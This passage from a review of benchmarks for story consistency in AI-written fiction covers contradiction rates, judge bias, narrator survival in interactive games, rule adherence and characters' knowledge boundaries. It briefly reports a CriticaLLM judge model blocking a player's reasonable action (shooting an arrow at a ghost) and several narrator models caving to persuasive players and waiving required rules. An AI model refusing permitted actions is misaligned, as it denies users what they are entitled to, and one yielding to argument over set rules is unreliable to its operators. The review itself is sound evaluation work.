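Li and colleagues recorded how far through the story each fact and its contradiction appeared, for seven subtypes of error. They conclude that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through, but only two of the seven subtypes have an average position in that range. Four average between 34% and 40%, and perspective confusions average 12%.

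This is probably because the checker sometimes lists the later passage as the "fact" and the earlier one as the "contradiction". For geographical contradictions, the average positions are 20.4% and 39.2% of the way through the story. That is a difference of 18.8 points, but the average distance between the two passages is 31.0 points. The two figures would match if the contradiction always came second. With each pair in story order, the averages become about 14% and 45%. In a 9,000-word lighthouse story, the tower would be on the north cliff at around word 1,300 and on the south cliff at around word 4,100. With the same correction, the later passage averages between 40% and 51% for every subtype except perspective confusions, so the original conclusion is about right.

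Even so, these errors come early, since two passages at random points in a story would fall, on average, 33% and 67% of the way through. Models may make fewer mistakes later in a story, but the judge may also miss more of the errors in later chapters. Planting similar errors at known points throughout a story would help separate these explanations.

Some types of error tend to occur in the same stories. Errors of factual detail correlate with characterization errors (0.30), world-building errors (0.26) and timeline errors (0.18). These correlations are weak, and they pool all the models, so they partly reflect that weaker models make more errors of every kind. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation between factual and characterization errors is 0.53 within GLM-4.6's stories alone. Li and colleagues suspect that the errors share underlying causes. Alternatively, the judge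 may report one mistake in two categories. If Ines forgets that her brother's eyes are grey, that could count as both a memory contradiction and an appearance mismatch.

Correlations for individual models can be based on very few errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlation between style errors and factual errors is 0.43, but the model's published rate of style errors implies only about seven in 1,998 stories.

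### Uncertainty in erroneous passages

Li and colleagues also tested whether models are less certain when they make mistakes. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The result is in bits. If a model gives "sank" a probability of 100% after "The anchor", the entropy is 0. If it gives "sank" and "floated" 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit, and at 90% and 10% it is about 0.47 bits.

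In stories by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the average entropy was 1.14 bits over the whole text and 1.28 bits in passages with errors, which is 12% higher. For the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the figures were 1.07 and 1.28 bits, a difference of 19%. Li and colleagues infer that the models do not "err unknowingly", and propose using high entropy to trigger a check while the model is writing.

The experiment doesn't establish that much, because passages with errors tend to contain names, ages, dates and colours, and a model has many reasonable options when it first writes one of these. Entropy is high when a story first gives the colour of Ines's eyes, although no colour could be wrong at that point. A better experiment would compare passages with errors to correct passages that state similar facts. It would also need to measure how many errors a given entropy threshold catches and how many false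 alarms it raises. Some errors should have low entropy anyway, such as the sinking anchor, which is predictable from real-world text.

### Summaries and retellings with human originals

ConStory-Bench has no human-written stories for comparison, so its scores don't show how many errors the judge would report in a competent author's work. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov made this comparison in a smaller study in *Finding Flawed Fictions*. They asked models to summarize 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each, and to write modern retellings of the 207 original stories in FlawedFictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a verifier, then checked the originals and the models' versions for continuity errors.

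In the summary task, it flagged 31% of the originals and at least 45% of each model's summaries, flagging GPT-4o's least often. In the retelling task, it flagged 14% of the originals, 27% of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini. The rates for the other models fell between Haiku's and GPT-4o-mini's.

Summaries often left out an event that later events depended on, so that a dragon, for example, chases the prince while apparently still asleep. Retellings often kept an event that made sense only in the old setting. If a horse talks to its owner in a modern city and nobody reacts, the detector counts that as an error. This is reasonable for many stories, but some modern fiction treats magic as ordinary, so the detector may be wrong in a few of these cases.

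A few old tales do contradict themselves, but most of the 14% of originals that were flagged are probably false alarms. The same detector wrongly flagged about 15% of the unaltered stories in the main FlawedFictions test, going by its precision and recall. So the 27% flagged for Claude 3.5 Haiku isn't a direct measure of how many of its retellings contain errors.

If *f* is the share of consistent stories that a detector flags and *r* is the share of flawed stories that it flags, then a set of stories in which a share *p* is flawed will have a flagged rate of

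*d* = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

and therefore

*p* = (*d* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With *f* = 0.14 from the originals and *r* = 0.63 from the planted errors, the estimated share of flawed retellings is 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 80% for GPT-4o-mini. Haiku's figure doesn't change because the missed errors and false alarms happen to cancel out. Both estimates assume the detector behaves the same on modern retellings as on old tales, which is doubtful.

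The flag rate for the summaries is harder to correct because they are shorter than the originals. Detectors do worse on long stories, and the originals were presumably well over 1,000 words. If human-written tales as short as the summaries would be flagged less than 31% of the time, the models introduced more errors than the comparison suggests. Human-written summaries of the same tales would be a better control.

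### How a score can mislead

A model can avoid contradictions by committing to very little. If the lighthouse story says only that the boat comes "now and then", no arrival can be late. A more ambitious story with a fixed schedule and five arrivals, one of them on the wrong day, has more contradictions per word. To correct for this, evaluators can also divide the number of contradictions by the number of chances to make one. A fact ledger can supply that number if it records how often later scenes use an earlier premise. The more ambitious story uses its schedule five times and contradicts it once. Alternatively, the prompt can set the premises and require scenes that depend on them, so that every model faces the same risks.

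Stopping early also improves a model's density. All the ConStory-Bench prompts ask for at least 8,000 words. About two thirds of the stories by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that length, but only 2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, and GPT-4o wrote nothing over 3,000 words. To address this, Li, Yang and colleagues set minimum lengths, while Wan and Chen accepted a story only if it came within 20% of its target. On the first attempt, 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's 10,000-word stories passed, but only 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's did. The pass rate is worth publishing alongside the density because missing the requested length is also a failure. Cutting every story to the same length takes less computing than generating new ones, but it can remove an ending that explains an apparent contradiction.

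Refusals can remove difficult prompts from a model's average. GPT-4o completed 1,774 of the 2,000 stories and MiniMax-M1 completed 1,716, compared with 1,990 for GPT-5. Li and colleagues attribute the missing stories to safety filters. Nobody knows whether the refused prompts would have produced more contradictions, but if GPT-4o's missing stories had averaged three errors per 10,000 words, its error density would have been 0.97 instead of 0.71. Models should be compared on the prompts that all of them completed, with refusal rates listed separately.

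Counting refusals as failures changes a model's score, sometimes drastically. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, came second with 93% when another Claude model answered the questions it refused, but 94th with 56% when refusals counted as wrong. In scoring story consistency, refusals belong in a separate column because a refusal is neither a consistent story nor an inconsistent one.

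A single judge may also favour some styles of writing. ConStory-Bench's judge and its best-scoring model, GPT-5, both come from OpenAI. GPT-5 may well be the most consistent writer in the test, but nobody can tell how much the choice of judge affected its score without trying other judges. Wan and Chen acknowledge the same problem with their DeepSeek judge. It gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a worse score than GPT-5.6 Luna, which is mildly reassuring, but bias could still have narrowed the gap.

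Their tests show that style can also cause false alarms. When they inserted 24 pairs of consistent statements into stories, the judge reported 6 pairs as the type of contradiction being tested and 79% as an error of some kind, most often a shift in style caused by the inserted text. A writer with an uneven style could trigger similar false alarms. Using judges from at least two companies would reveal some of this bias, but two judges can share a bias, so people still need to check some of the errors reported for each writer.

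Deliberate twists are the hardest problem to fix. Li and colleagues' method can't tell them from errors, so a model that writes clever plots may score worse than one that writes dull ones. The score should include only contradictions that remain unexplained after a second reader, human or automatic, has checked the rest of the story. Asking each model for two versions of a story, one with a twist and one without, would also help. If people find the same number of real errors in both but the detector reports more in the version with the twist, the extra reports show how heavily the score penalizes twists.

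## Testing a narrator who must respond to a player

A narrator is the model that describes the world and the results of a player's actions, but the player also adds to the story. A player can say on turn 30 that Ines still has the key she dropped on turn 12. If the narrator agrees, the story contradicts itself. Ignoring the player keeps the story consistent but leaves the player with no part in it. A good response addresses what the player tried to do without contradicting what is already true in the story.

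Facts also accumulate from turn to turn, and one contradiction can affect everything after it. Once the lamp room has opened without a key, it is hard to tell whether a later scene inside the room is a new error or a consequence of the old one. Evaluators can avoid this problem by stopping at the first conflict and measuring the survival rate, which is the share of sessions still free of detected conflict after a given number of turns.

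### NCP-Bench

In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues built a benchmark called NCP-Bench (short for "narrative commitment preservation") from the synopses of 100 films. The player plays one character, such as Tony Stark in *Iron Man*. Each film comes with about 17 initial facts, 12 commitments and a reference plot of 15 steps. The facts cover only what the player's character could know at the start. Some record what hasn't happened yet, for example that Stark hasn't begun to build any armour.

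The commitments are rules about how the story may develop, and they come in three types. Here is how each might look in a lighthouse game that begins on day 5, just after Ines drops the key:

- **Invariant** (something must stay true for part of the story): Tomas doesn't learn that his mother is alive until her letter arrives.
- **Ordering** (one event must come before another): Ines recovers the key before she enters the lamp room.
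- **Achievement** (the story must reach a goal): Ines lights the lamp before the boat comes on day 10.

A second model acts as the player. It sees only what a human player would see and is instructed to be difficult by accusing people too early, skipping ahead or misusing objects, but always through actions within the story. After each narrator response, an auditor model extracts the facts that the response adds or ends, then checks the response for conflicts with the fact ledger, the commitments or the player's action. The narrator may block an action, but it must acknowledge the attempt and explain the outcome.

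If the auditor finds a conflict, it checks again, and a confirmed conflict ends the session. Otherwise it updates the ledger, the position in the plot and the status of the commitments. A session succeeds when the story fulfils every achievement commitment, and survives if it reaches 100 turns without a conflict.

The narrator's prompt includes the current facts, the commitments and the current plot step. A narrator can still contradict a fact in its prompt, so the benchmark is not mainly a test of memory. Ma and colleagues suggest that models fail partly because they have to reconstruct the state of the world from the conversation, but that explanation doesn't fit here because the prompt supplies that state.

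### Two turns at the lamp room door

Suppose the ledger records that the lamp room is locked and its only key is on the sea floor. On the first turn, the player has Ines take the key from her pocket and unlock the door. The narrator replies that her pocket is empty and that she remembers the splash. The narrator has acknowledged the attempt and explained why it failed, so the auditor finds no conflict and the game continues.

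On the second turn, the player insists that Ines never dropped the key, that it is in her hand, and that she is turning it in the lock. The table shows how the auditor should judge four possible responses.

| Narrator's response | Result |
|---|---|
| The key turns, and Ines steps into the lamp room. | Fact conflict (the key is on the sea floor) and commitment conflict (she hasn't recovered it) |
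| Fog rolls in from the west, and a gull lands on the railing. | Player-input conflict |
| Ines's fingers close on nothing, and the lock doesn't move. | No conflict |
| Tomas comes up the stairs with the key, which his net brought up that morning. | No conflict; the ledger now says that Tomas has the key |

The last response gives the player a way in without accepting that Ines never dropped the key. The solution is rather convenient, but NCP-Bench doesn't measure plot quality.

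Similar failures occurred in the real sessions. In one based on *From Russia with Love*, the player sent a message, and the narrator replied that he had deleted it without sending it. In another, based on *Casino Royale*, the player pointed out two suspects to security, and the narrator made both vanish.

### Results

The table shows results for six narrators, with Gemini-2.5-Flash as both player and auditor. These models date from 2024 to early 2026, so stronger ones are now available. The last column, calculated for this report, is the number of sessions with a fact conflict divided by the total number of turns.

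| Narrator | Average turns | Plot completed | Fact conflict | Commitment conflict | Player-input conflict | Fact conflicts per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% | 24% | 31% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% | 32% | 11% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% | 33% | 26% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% | 32% | 23% | 3.5 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% | 47% | 12% | 8.3 |
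| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% | 54% | 11% | 22.9 |

GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42% of its sessions got through 20 turns without a conflict. Across all six models, 3.5% of the 600 sessions reached turn 100 without one. The three conflict columns can add up to more than 100% because one response can cause several types of conflict.

Kimi-K2.5 contradicted the ledger about 19 times as often per turn as GPT-5.2. The share of sessions with a fact conflict makes the models look more alike, ranging only from 40% to 68%. Nearly every session ends in some conflict, so these percentages mostly reflect which type of conflict ended the session.

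### Risk per turn

If the risk of a conflict were the same on every turn, a session would survive *t* turns with probability (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>, where *h* is the risk per turn. For GPT-5.2,

(1 − *h*)<sup>20</sup> = 0.42, so *h* = 1 − 0.42<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 0.042

A 42% survival rate over 20 turns corresponds to a risk of about 4.2% per turn. With only 100 sessions, the 42% could easily be ten points off in either direction, which would put the risk between 3.2% and 5.5%. For 90% of sessions to survive 20 turns, the per-turn risk would have to be about 0.5%.

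The published averages show that the risk was lower in later turns. At a constant 4.2% per turn, sessions with a limit of 100 turns would last 23 turns on average, but GPT-5.2's lasted 33. Even if all the sessions that ended by turn 20 had ended on that turn, the other 42 must have lasted at least another 31 turns on average, which corresponds to a risk of no more than about 3% per turn.

One likely reason is that the difficult sessions ended early. Suppose half of the sessions have a 10% risk per turn and the other half 1%. The average risk is 5.5% on the first turn, but after 20 turns most of the difficult sessions have ended and the average among the rest is about 2.2%, although no session has become safer. The risk within a session could even rise as the ledger grows, because there are more facts to contradict.

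Sessions can also stop without a conflict, for example because the model returns nothing usable. *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a Kaplan–Meier curve, a method from medical statistics. For each turn, the method takes the share of sessions still running that get through without a conflict, then multiplies these shares together. Suppose 10 of 100 sessions have a conflict on turn 1, another 30 then break off for technical reasons, and 6 of the remaining 60 have a conflict on turn 2. Estimated survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Counting the 30 interrupted sessions as survivors would give 84%, and counting them as failures would give 54%.

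The curve is unreliable once few sessions are left. A model that stops after three steps could get a perfect score for all the steps it never wrote, so Chen, Li and colleagues also calculate a stricter score that counts survival as zero once no sessions remain to observe.

### Why a slow narrator survives longer

GPT-5.2's sessions lasted twice as long as DeepSeek-V3.2's but covered less of the plot. The difference in pace is probably larger than the table shows. In *Iron Man*, sessions that ended on turn 2 received credit for one of the 13 plot steps, so sessions seem to get the opening step automatically. Without that step, which is about 7% of an average plot, GPT-5.2 advanced about 3% in 33 turns and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 8% in 16.

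A narrator that moves the plot forward has to state new facts, move characters around and end earlier states, and any of these can cause a conflict. Ordering commitments also matter more as the story approaches the events they concern. If Ines instead spends 40 turns outside the locked door, the narrator mostly has to remember that it is locked. A narrator that advances the plot may also start to disregard the player's input, and GPT-5.2 did have the highest share of sessions with player-input conflicts.

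A small test with a human narrator confirms that a narrator can survive by stalling. Playing *Iron Man* against the same kind of difficult player, a human author completed all 13 steps in 19 turns without a conflict. In another session, aiming to last as long as possible, the author survived all 100 turns but completed only 5 steps. GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns in this film and never got past the first step. One author and one film can't establish how well people do in general, but they show that survival rates should be reported with a measure of progress.

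### Changing the auditor, the player and the memory

A single alarm ends a session, so survival rates are very sensitive to false alarms. An auditor that wrongly reported a conflict on 1% of turns would end 18% of sessions within 20 turns, even if there were no real conflicts. Human experts reviewed the final results of 100 GPT-4o-mini sessions and disputed only four conflicts, all borderline cases about whether a fact had changed or a character had learned something. About 95 of these sessions ended in a conflict, so around 96% of the alarms were right. Any conflicts the auditor missed on earlier turns would still make survival look better than it was.

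Some of the undisputed conflicts may also depend on a strict standard. In a session based on *Alien*, the ledger placed Dallas on the bridge, and the narrator then described him standing in a doorway without mentioning that he had moved. Ma and colleagues count this as a contradiction, though a more lenient reader would assume that he had walked there.

Three auditors gave similar overall results for GPT-4o-mini as narrator. They found fact conflicts in 60%, 64% and 67% of sessions, and commitment conflicts in 26%, 32% and 41%. GPT-5.2 was the strictest auditor and passed no sessions, while the other two passed five each. Ma and colleagues made this comparison with only one narrator, so it doesn't show that the auditors would rank the six narrators in the same order.

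They also varied the player and the narrator's memory, using GPT-4o-mini as the narrator and GPT-5.4-mini as the auditor:

| Condition | Average turns | Fact conflict | Commitment conflict | Player-input conflict | Reached turn 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult player | 22.2 | 60% | 26% | 13% | 3 |
| Cooperative player | 46.1 | 56% | 9% | 18% | 19 |
| Difficult player, narrator with HiAgent memory | 30.1 | 59% | 4% | 38% | 3 |

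When the player followed the story, sessions lasted twice as long, but 81% still ended in a conflict. The share of sessions with a fact conflict barely fell, though the rate of fact conflicts fell by more than half, from 2.7 to 1.2 per 100 turns. The difficult player therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the risk.

HiAgent, a memory system that summarizes earlier parts of an interaction, nearly eliminated commitment conflicts, but the narrator ignored or overrode the player's actions much more often. Longer sessions give a narrator more chances to do this, but the rate per turn also rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. Ma and colleagues suspect that the summaries lose the details of what the player did. If a summary reduces "Ines ties a rope to the railing and climbs down" to "Ines searches for the key", the narrator may write as if she were still at the door. Chen, Li and colleagues similarly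 found that adding planning or memory modules didn't always improve consistency.

### Players who argue

A narrator can remember a rule and still break it because the player argues persuasively. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, tested this separately from memory. In *Call of Cthulhu*, a horror role-playing game, risky actions require a dice roll. Each of their 5,376 test cases gives a model the true situation and one statement by the player, and the model decides whether the action needs a roll. Experienced players checked the answer key.

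The 22 models wrongly waived a required roll in 9.3% of cases and demanded an unnecessary one in 0.08%, so nearly all of their mistakes favoured the player. But the cases that needed no roll were routine and risk-free, which made unnecessary demands unlikely.

How the player worded the action made a large difference. The models were wrong 3.6% of the time when the player stated the action plainly and 17.1% when the player added a plausible but irrelevant argument, such as that a wall's rough bricks make it easy to climb. In the lighthouse game, a player might argue that the key must still open the door because brass doesn't rust. The models were wrong 9.6% of the time when the player claimed expertise and 6.8% when the player downplayed the danger.

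Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 had an error rate of 14%, GPT-5.4 18% and GPT-5.5 7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest rate, 2.5%, although it lasted only 16 turns on average in NCP-Bench. A model can evidently resist a persuasive player in a single decision and still fail to keep a world consistent over many turns.

In *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games*, Rahmati and Zhao (2026) had 33 people question a suspect in a fictional missing-person case. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, played the suspect. In the plain version, ten players got a full confession within 20 minutes. One invented a GPS tracker, and another pretended to be the suspect's lawyer. In a second version, one model call chose which fact the suspect could reveal, another wrote the dialogue, and a third checked whether the dialogue had conveyed the fact. Nobody got a confession,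 but players could only get one after completing four phases, and nobody found more than three of the contradictions needed to advance.

The second version also cut the share of replies with a serious error from 17.8% to 6.3%. Most of the errors in the plain version were invented alibis, such as a visit to a depot that the game's author had never planned. An invented alibi doesn't necessarily contradict the story, so these figures aren't comparable with NCP-Bench's conflict rates. Under the stricter control, however, players complained that the suspect volunteered facts for no reason.

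A separate judge that vets every action can make a game feel unresponsive too. Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) tested such a judge in *CriticaLLM*, using a simplified version of *Dungeons & Dragons* with nine experienced players. Eight found the story at least fairly coherent, but six felt that their choices had little or no impact, and five felt that the system tended to misunderstand their intentions. The judge also refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts aren't physical. The game could have allowed the shot and kept the ghost non-physical by having the arrow pass through it.

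### Checking a game without a judge model

A program can check exactly whether a narrator follows a game's rules if the game stores its state as numbers. *RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives each game a set of variables and a list of events, each with conditions and effects. In a lighthouse game, for example, the event "light the lamp" could require `has_key = 1` and reduce `oil` by 1. Each round, the narrator lists the events that happen, writes the scene and gives the variables' new values.

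The program then looks for two kinds of error. Lighting the lamp while `has_key` is 0 is an event-condition error, and leaving `oil` at 5 after lighting the lamp is a variable-update error. Beforehand, another program searches the states a game can reach to confirm that every event can happen and that the player can both win and lose. Only 125 of the 500 games written by five models passed this check.

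In ten-round sessions, Gemini 2.0 Flash Exp did best, with no errors in 76.5% of rounds. GPT-4o was error-free in 69.3%, which fell slightly to 66.8% over 25 rounds. These are old models, and the more lasting result is that a judge's rating was a poor guide to whether a model followed the rules. GPT-4o, as the judge, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the highest score for keeping to the facts about the main character, 0.991 out of 1, yet Claude updated 31% of the variables wrongly and only 11.3% of its rounds were free of rule errors.

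The program has the opposite limitation, because it doesn't check the text of the scene. If a narrator set `has_key` to 0 but still described Ines unlocking the door, the program would miss the contradiction. Huang and colleagues' system, which checks proposed changes to a game's files, has the same limitation. A thorough test needs a program to check the variables and a reader, human or automatic, to check the prose.

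### Language models as game simulators

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) also tested whether a model can work out the next state of a game when there is no story. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, they gave GPT-4 the state of a simple text game, its rules and an action. If the player turns on a tap above a cup, the model should record that the tap is on and that the cup fills. GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77% of the changes caused directly by an action, but only 50% of those that the world then produced by itself. In the lighthouse game, the supply boat's arrival would be a change of the second kind, since it comes whatever Ines does.

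When GPT-4 had to predict everything at once, it was right in at most 59.9% of the cases where something changed. Wang and colleagues point out that 0.599<sup>10</sup> is less than 1%, so such a simulator would almost never get through ten steps without an error. This calculation assumes that something changes on every step and that every error matters. A later survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), also warns that errors compound.

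Later results show how much those assumptions matter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on records of play to predict a game's output. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, its predictions matched the real output exactly 70.6% of the time. By the same arithmetic, only 3% of ten-step runs would match throughout. Yet when other models planned their actions inside this simulation, those actions, replayed in the real game, succeeded 92% as often as the actions of models that had played the real game. Many of the mismatches must have been differences in wording or details that didn't affect the outcome.

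Training made a large difference. In ALFWorld, a game of household tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted 77% of next states with three examples in its prompt, while the trained Qwen model predicted over 99%. But training on a game's own records is of limited use to a narrator whose world is new in every session.

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen-3.8-Max, keep a simulated world running. In one part of the test, a model reads a story in instalments and has to carry out its events in that world. The models did worst on cause and effect. For example, if a courier is supposed to deliver a card that a guard then uses to open a gate, the gate can end up open even though nobody handed over the card. In the hardest version, the models satisfied only 36% of these causal requirements on average. Checking only the final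 state would miss these failures, just as it would miss that Ines lit the lamp without recovering the key.

In another part, a program compared each model's predictions with the exact state of the world. When the models had only general descriptions of the rules and received no corrections, their average score fell from 0.27 to 0.04 (out of 1) as they predicted further ahead. When they saw the true result after each step, it fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. This supports giving a narrator an up-to-date ledger on every turn, although the narrators in NCP-Bench had one and often contradicted it.

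## Testing whether a character knows only what it should

A narrator needs all the facts of a story, but a character should know only some of them. A character's knowledge boundary separates what it could know from what it couldn't. Tomas's letter to his mother crosses this boundary, because only Ines and the reader know that his mother is alive. A model playing Tomas often has this fact in its prompt or in the earlier text of the story, and has to keep it out of his words and actions.

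A character can't know what hasn't happened yet, so on day 3 Tomas can't know that Ines will drop the key on day 5. He also can't know about things that don't exist in his fictional universe, so he has never heard of Sherlock Holmes unless there is a copy of the stories on the island. Within his own world and past, he knows only what he witnessed, heard from someone or could work out. He didn't see Ines drop the key, but if he notices that the cord around her neck is empty, he may reasonably guess that she has lost it. A test shouldn't count that guess as a violation.

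A character's false beliefs also matter. Tomas wrongly believes that his mother is dead, so if someone asks whether he will write to her this winter, he should say that she is dead, not "I don't know."

### Characters fixed at one point in their story

*TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of such boundaries. It places each of 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*, at particular moments, such as Hermione at Christmas in her first year at Hogwarts. Its 10,895 interview questions cover later events, earlier events the character missed, earlier events the character attended, and general knowledge of the past. Some contain a false premise, such as that Harry joined Slytherin (he joined Gryffindor).

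The prompt told the model what point in the story the character had reached and not to mention anything later. But in a sample of 600 questions, only 46% of GPT-4o's answers about future events were consistent with what the character knew, compared with 74% for events the character had missed and 90% for events the character had attended. None of the usual prompting methods got any model above 51% on future events. Supplying passages from the books lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score from 46.5% to 33.5%, because some passages came from later in the story.

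Adding a separate step before the answer did help. The model first worked out when the event in the question took place and whether the character was there, then received a reminder based on the result. This raised GPT-4o's score on future events from 46% to 94.5%, though its score on events the character had attended fell from 90% to 83%. These models are old now, but the result suggests that they could usually identify the limits of a character's knowledge when prompted to, and often failed to apply them when answering in character.

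### Recognizing a boundary and respecting it

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, September 2026) measures recognition and respect separately. It has 40 real and fictional characters from English-speaking countries, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. The model plays the 20 that the benchmark classes as historical. These characters shouldn't know about the other 20, which the benchmark classes as contemporary.

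For example, the model plays Shakespeare and gets a yes-or-no question about whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. The right answer is no. In a separate run, it gets a multiple-choice question about who taught her to play chess, and the right choice is "I cannot answer that question". Other questions use 30 modern concepts, such as smartphones, to test in the same way whether a character knows about things from after their time. Combining the yes-or-no and multiple-choice results gives four outcomes.

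| | Declines the factual question | Answers the factual question |
|---|---|---|
| **Says he doesn't know her** | Consistent | Compliance gap |
| **Says he knows her** | Incidental refusal | Recognition failure |

The next table shows the results in percent. The last two columns split the compliance gap by type of boundary.

| Model | Boundaries recognized | Abstained | Recognition failure | Compliance gap | Gap, other universe | Gap, modern concepts |
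|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 2.0 | 33.6 | 55.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 4.5 | 50.3 | 87.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 8.9 | 72.1 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 10.5 | 52.0 | 60.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 21.5 | 37.4 | 53.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 15.8 | 24.7 | 30.1 | 18.2 |

Every model violated boundaries it had recognized more often than boundaries it had missed. Qwen3 8B has the smallest gap, partly because it recognized so few boundaries, so a small gap isn't always a good sign.

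GPT-5.5's 45.2% averages two nearly opposite behaviours. Judging from the published percentages, it declined 86% to 96% of the questions about modern concepts but only 4% to 12% of those about people from another universe. When playing Shakespeare, for example, it would usually decline a question about his smartphone but answer one about who taught Beth Harmon chess. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people are harder to suppress than general concepts. The wording may also matter, because "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" makes no sense when put to Shakespeare, whereas the question about Beth Harmon could come from any quiz, and the model may answer it without taking its role into account.

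Some of the labels are doubtful. CHARM classes Rocky Balboa as a character from before 1900, so a model playing him is supposed to deny knowing the same 30 modern concepts as a model playing Shakespeare, although the later films about Rocky take place in this century. The scores also include no questions that the character ought to answer, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score for abstention.

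### Checking for real-world override

When a model answers a question that its character couldn't, it may be guessing or using what it learned in training. Real-world override means using knowledge from training where the story or role requires something else. Han and colleagues count a violation as an override if it meets three conditions, which can be illustrated with a model that plays Shakespeare and is asked about Beth Harmon's chess teacher. The model must first have said, as Shakespeare, that he doesn't know Harmon. It must then have chosen the true answer about her teacher, and it must give the same answer when it plays Harmon herself.

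They applied this check to the 732 questions about people from another universe. In the table, "violations" are cases where the model recognized the boundary and answered anyway. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Violations | True answer chosen | Confirmed overrides | Share of true answers | Share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 407 | 388 | 388 | 100% | 95% |
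| GPT-5.5 | 643 | 519 | 510 | 98% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 571 | 60 | 47 | 78% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 446 | 243 | 212 | 87% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 390 | 234 | 189 | 81% | 48% |
| Qwen3 8B | 220 | 101 | 51 | 50% | 23% |

Override accounts for nearly all of Gemini 3.5 Flash's violations but very few of GPT-4o's. Han and colleagues instead report it as a share of true answers, which makes it look like the main problem for five of the six models. Those percentages are based on very different numbers of answers, from 60 for GPT-4o to 519 for GPT-5.5.

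GPT-4o chose the true answer in only 11% of its violations. Picking at random among the four options other than "I cannot answer" would have given about 25%, so it seems to have avoided the true answer. It may have been playing an ignorant Shakespeare by having him answer wrongly. The prompt partly encourages this, because it tells the model to select the correct answer and also to choose the answer the character would most likely give. The multiple-choice format also doesn't let Shakespeare ask who Beth Harmon is, as he could in an open conversation.

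Testing recognition and abstention in separate runs also affects the results. When Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o both questions in the same conversation, with the yes-or-no question first, its abstention rate on questions about another universe rose from 10.4% to 80.6%. They caution that the model may only have been staying consistent with its previous "no". That caveat hardly matters to someone running a game. A short reminder of what the character doesn't know may be a simple way to prevent violations. Ahn and colleagues' extra step worked similarly.

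### Asking the dead about later events

Death gives a knowledge boundary an exact date. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them who was president of the United States at various times before and after their deaths. They used three measures:

- The **abstention rate** is the share of responses in which the character declines to answer or says that it lacks the knowledge.
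- The **answer rate** is the share of responses that give an answer.
- **Conditional accuracy** is the share of correct answers among responses that don't abstain.

A response can both decline to answer and answer anyway, so the abstention and answer rates can add up to more than 100%. On questions about events after the character's death, Llama 3.1 8B abstained in 18.7% of responses and answered in 93.8%, so at least one in eight did both. When it played Marie Curie, the character didn't know who the 46th president was, so she asked her husband Pierre, who died in 1906, and he told her it was Joe Biden. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstained 9.6% of the time, and Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1-nano each abstained less than 3% of the time.

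If a model had the right death date for its character and applied it strictly, it would start abstaining abruptly at that date. For Llama and Claude, abstention instead rose gradually over the years around the death, which Bai and colleagues take to mean that the models have no clear boundary. But the curve is an average over many characters, so it would also look gradual if a model placed some deaths a few years early and others a few years late, then applied each date strictly. When asked in role, Llama got the year wrong for about one in six characters. A separate curve for each character would show which explanation is right.

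Role-play also made the answers less accurate. Without a role, the models answered every question about presidents correctly. In a role, Llama's conditional accuracy fell to 92%, and Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano lost about as much, while Claude lost very little. Accuracy also fell with living public figures, so the drop wasn't caused by the character being dead. On yes-or-no questions about whether an artwork came out in a given year, Llama's accuracy fell from 85% to 39%. Guessing would give 50%, so the role must have biased its answers systematically.

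A stricter prompt gave the character's year of death and told the model to compare it with the date of the event. Llama's abstention rate for events after the character's death rose by about 75 percentage points, to 94%. But its conditional accuracy fell by another 6.5 points, so the stricter prompt also made the character less reliable about facts it was allowed to know.

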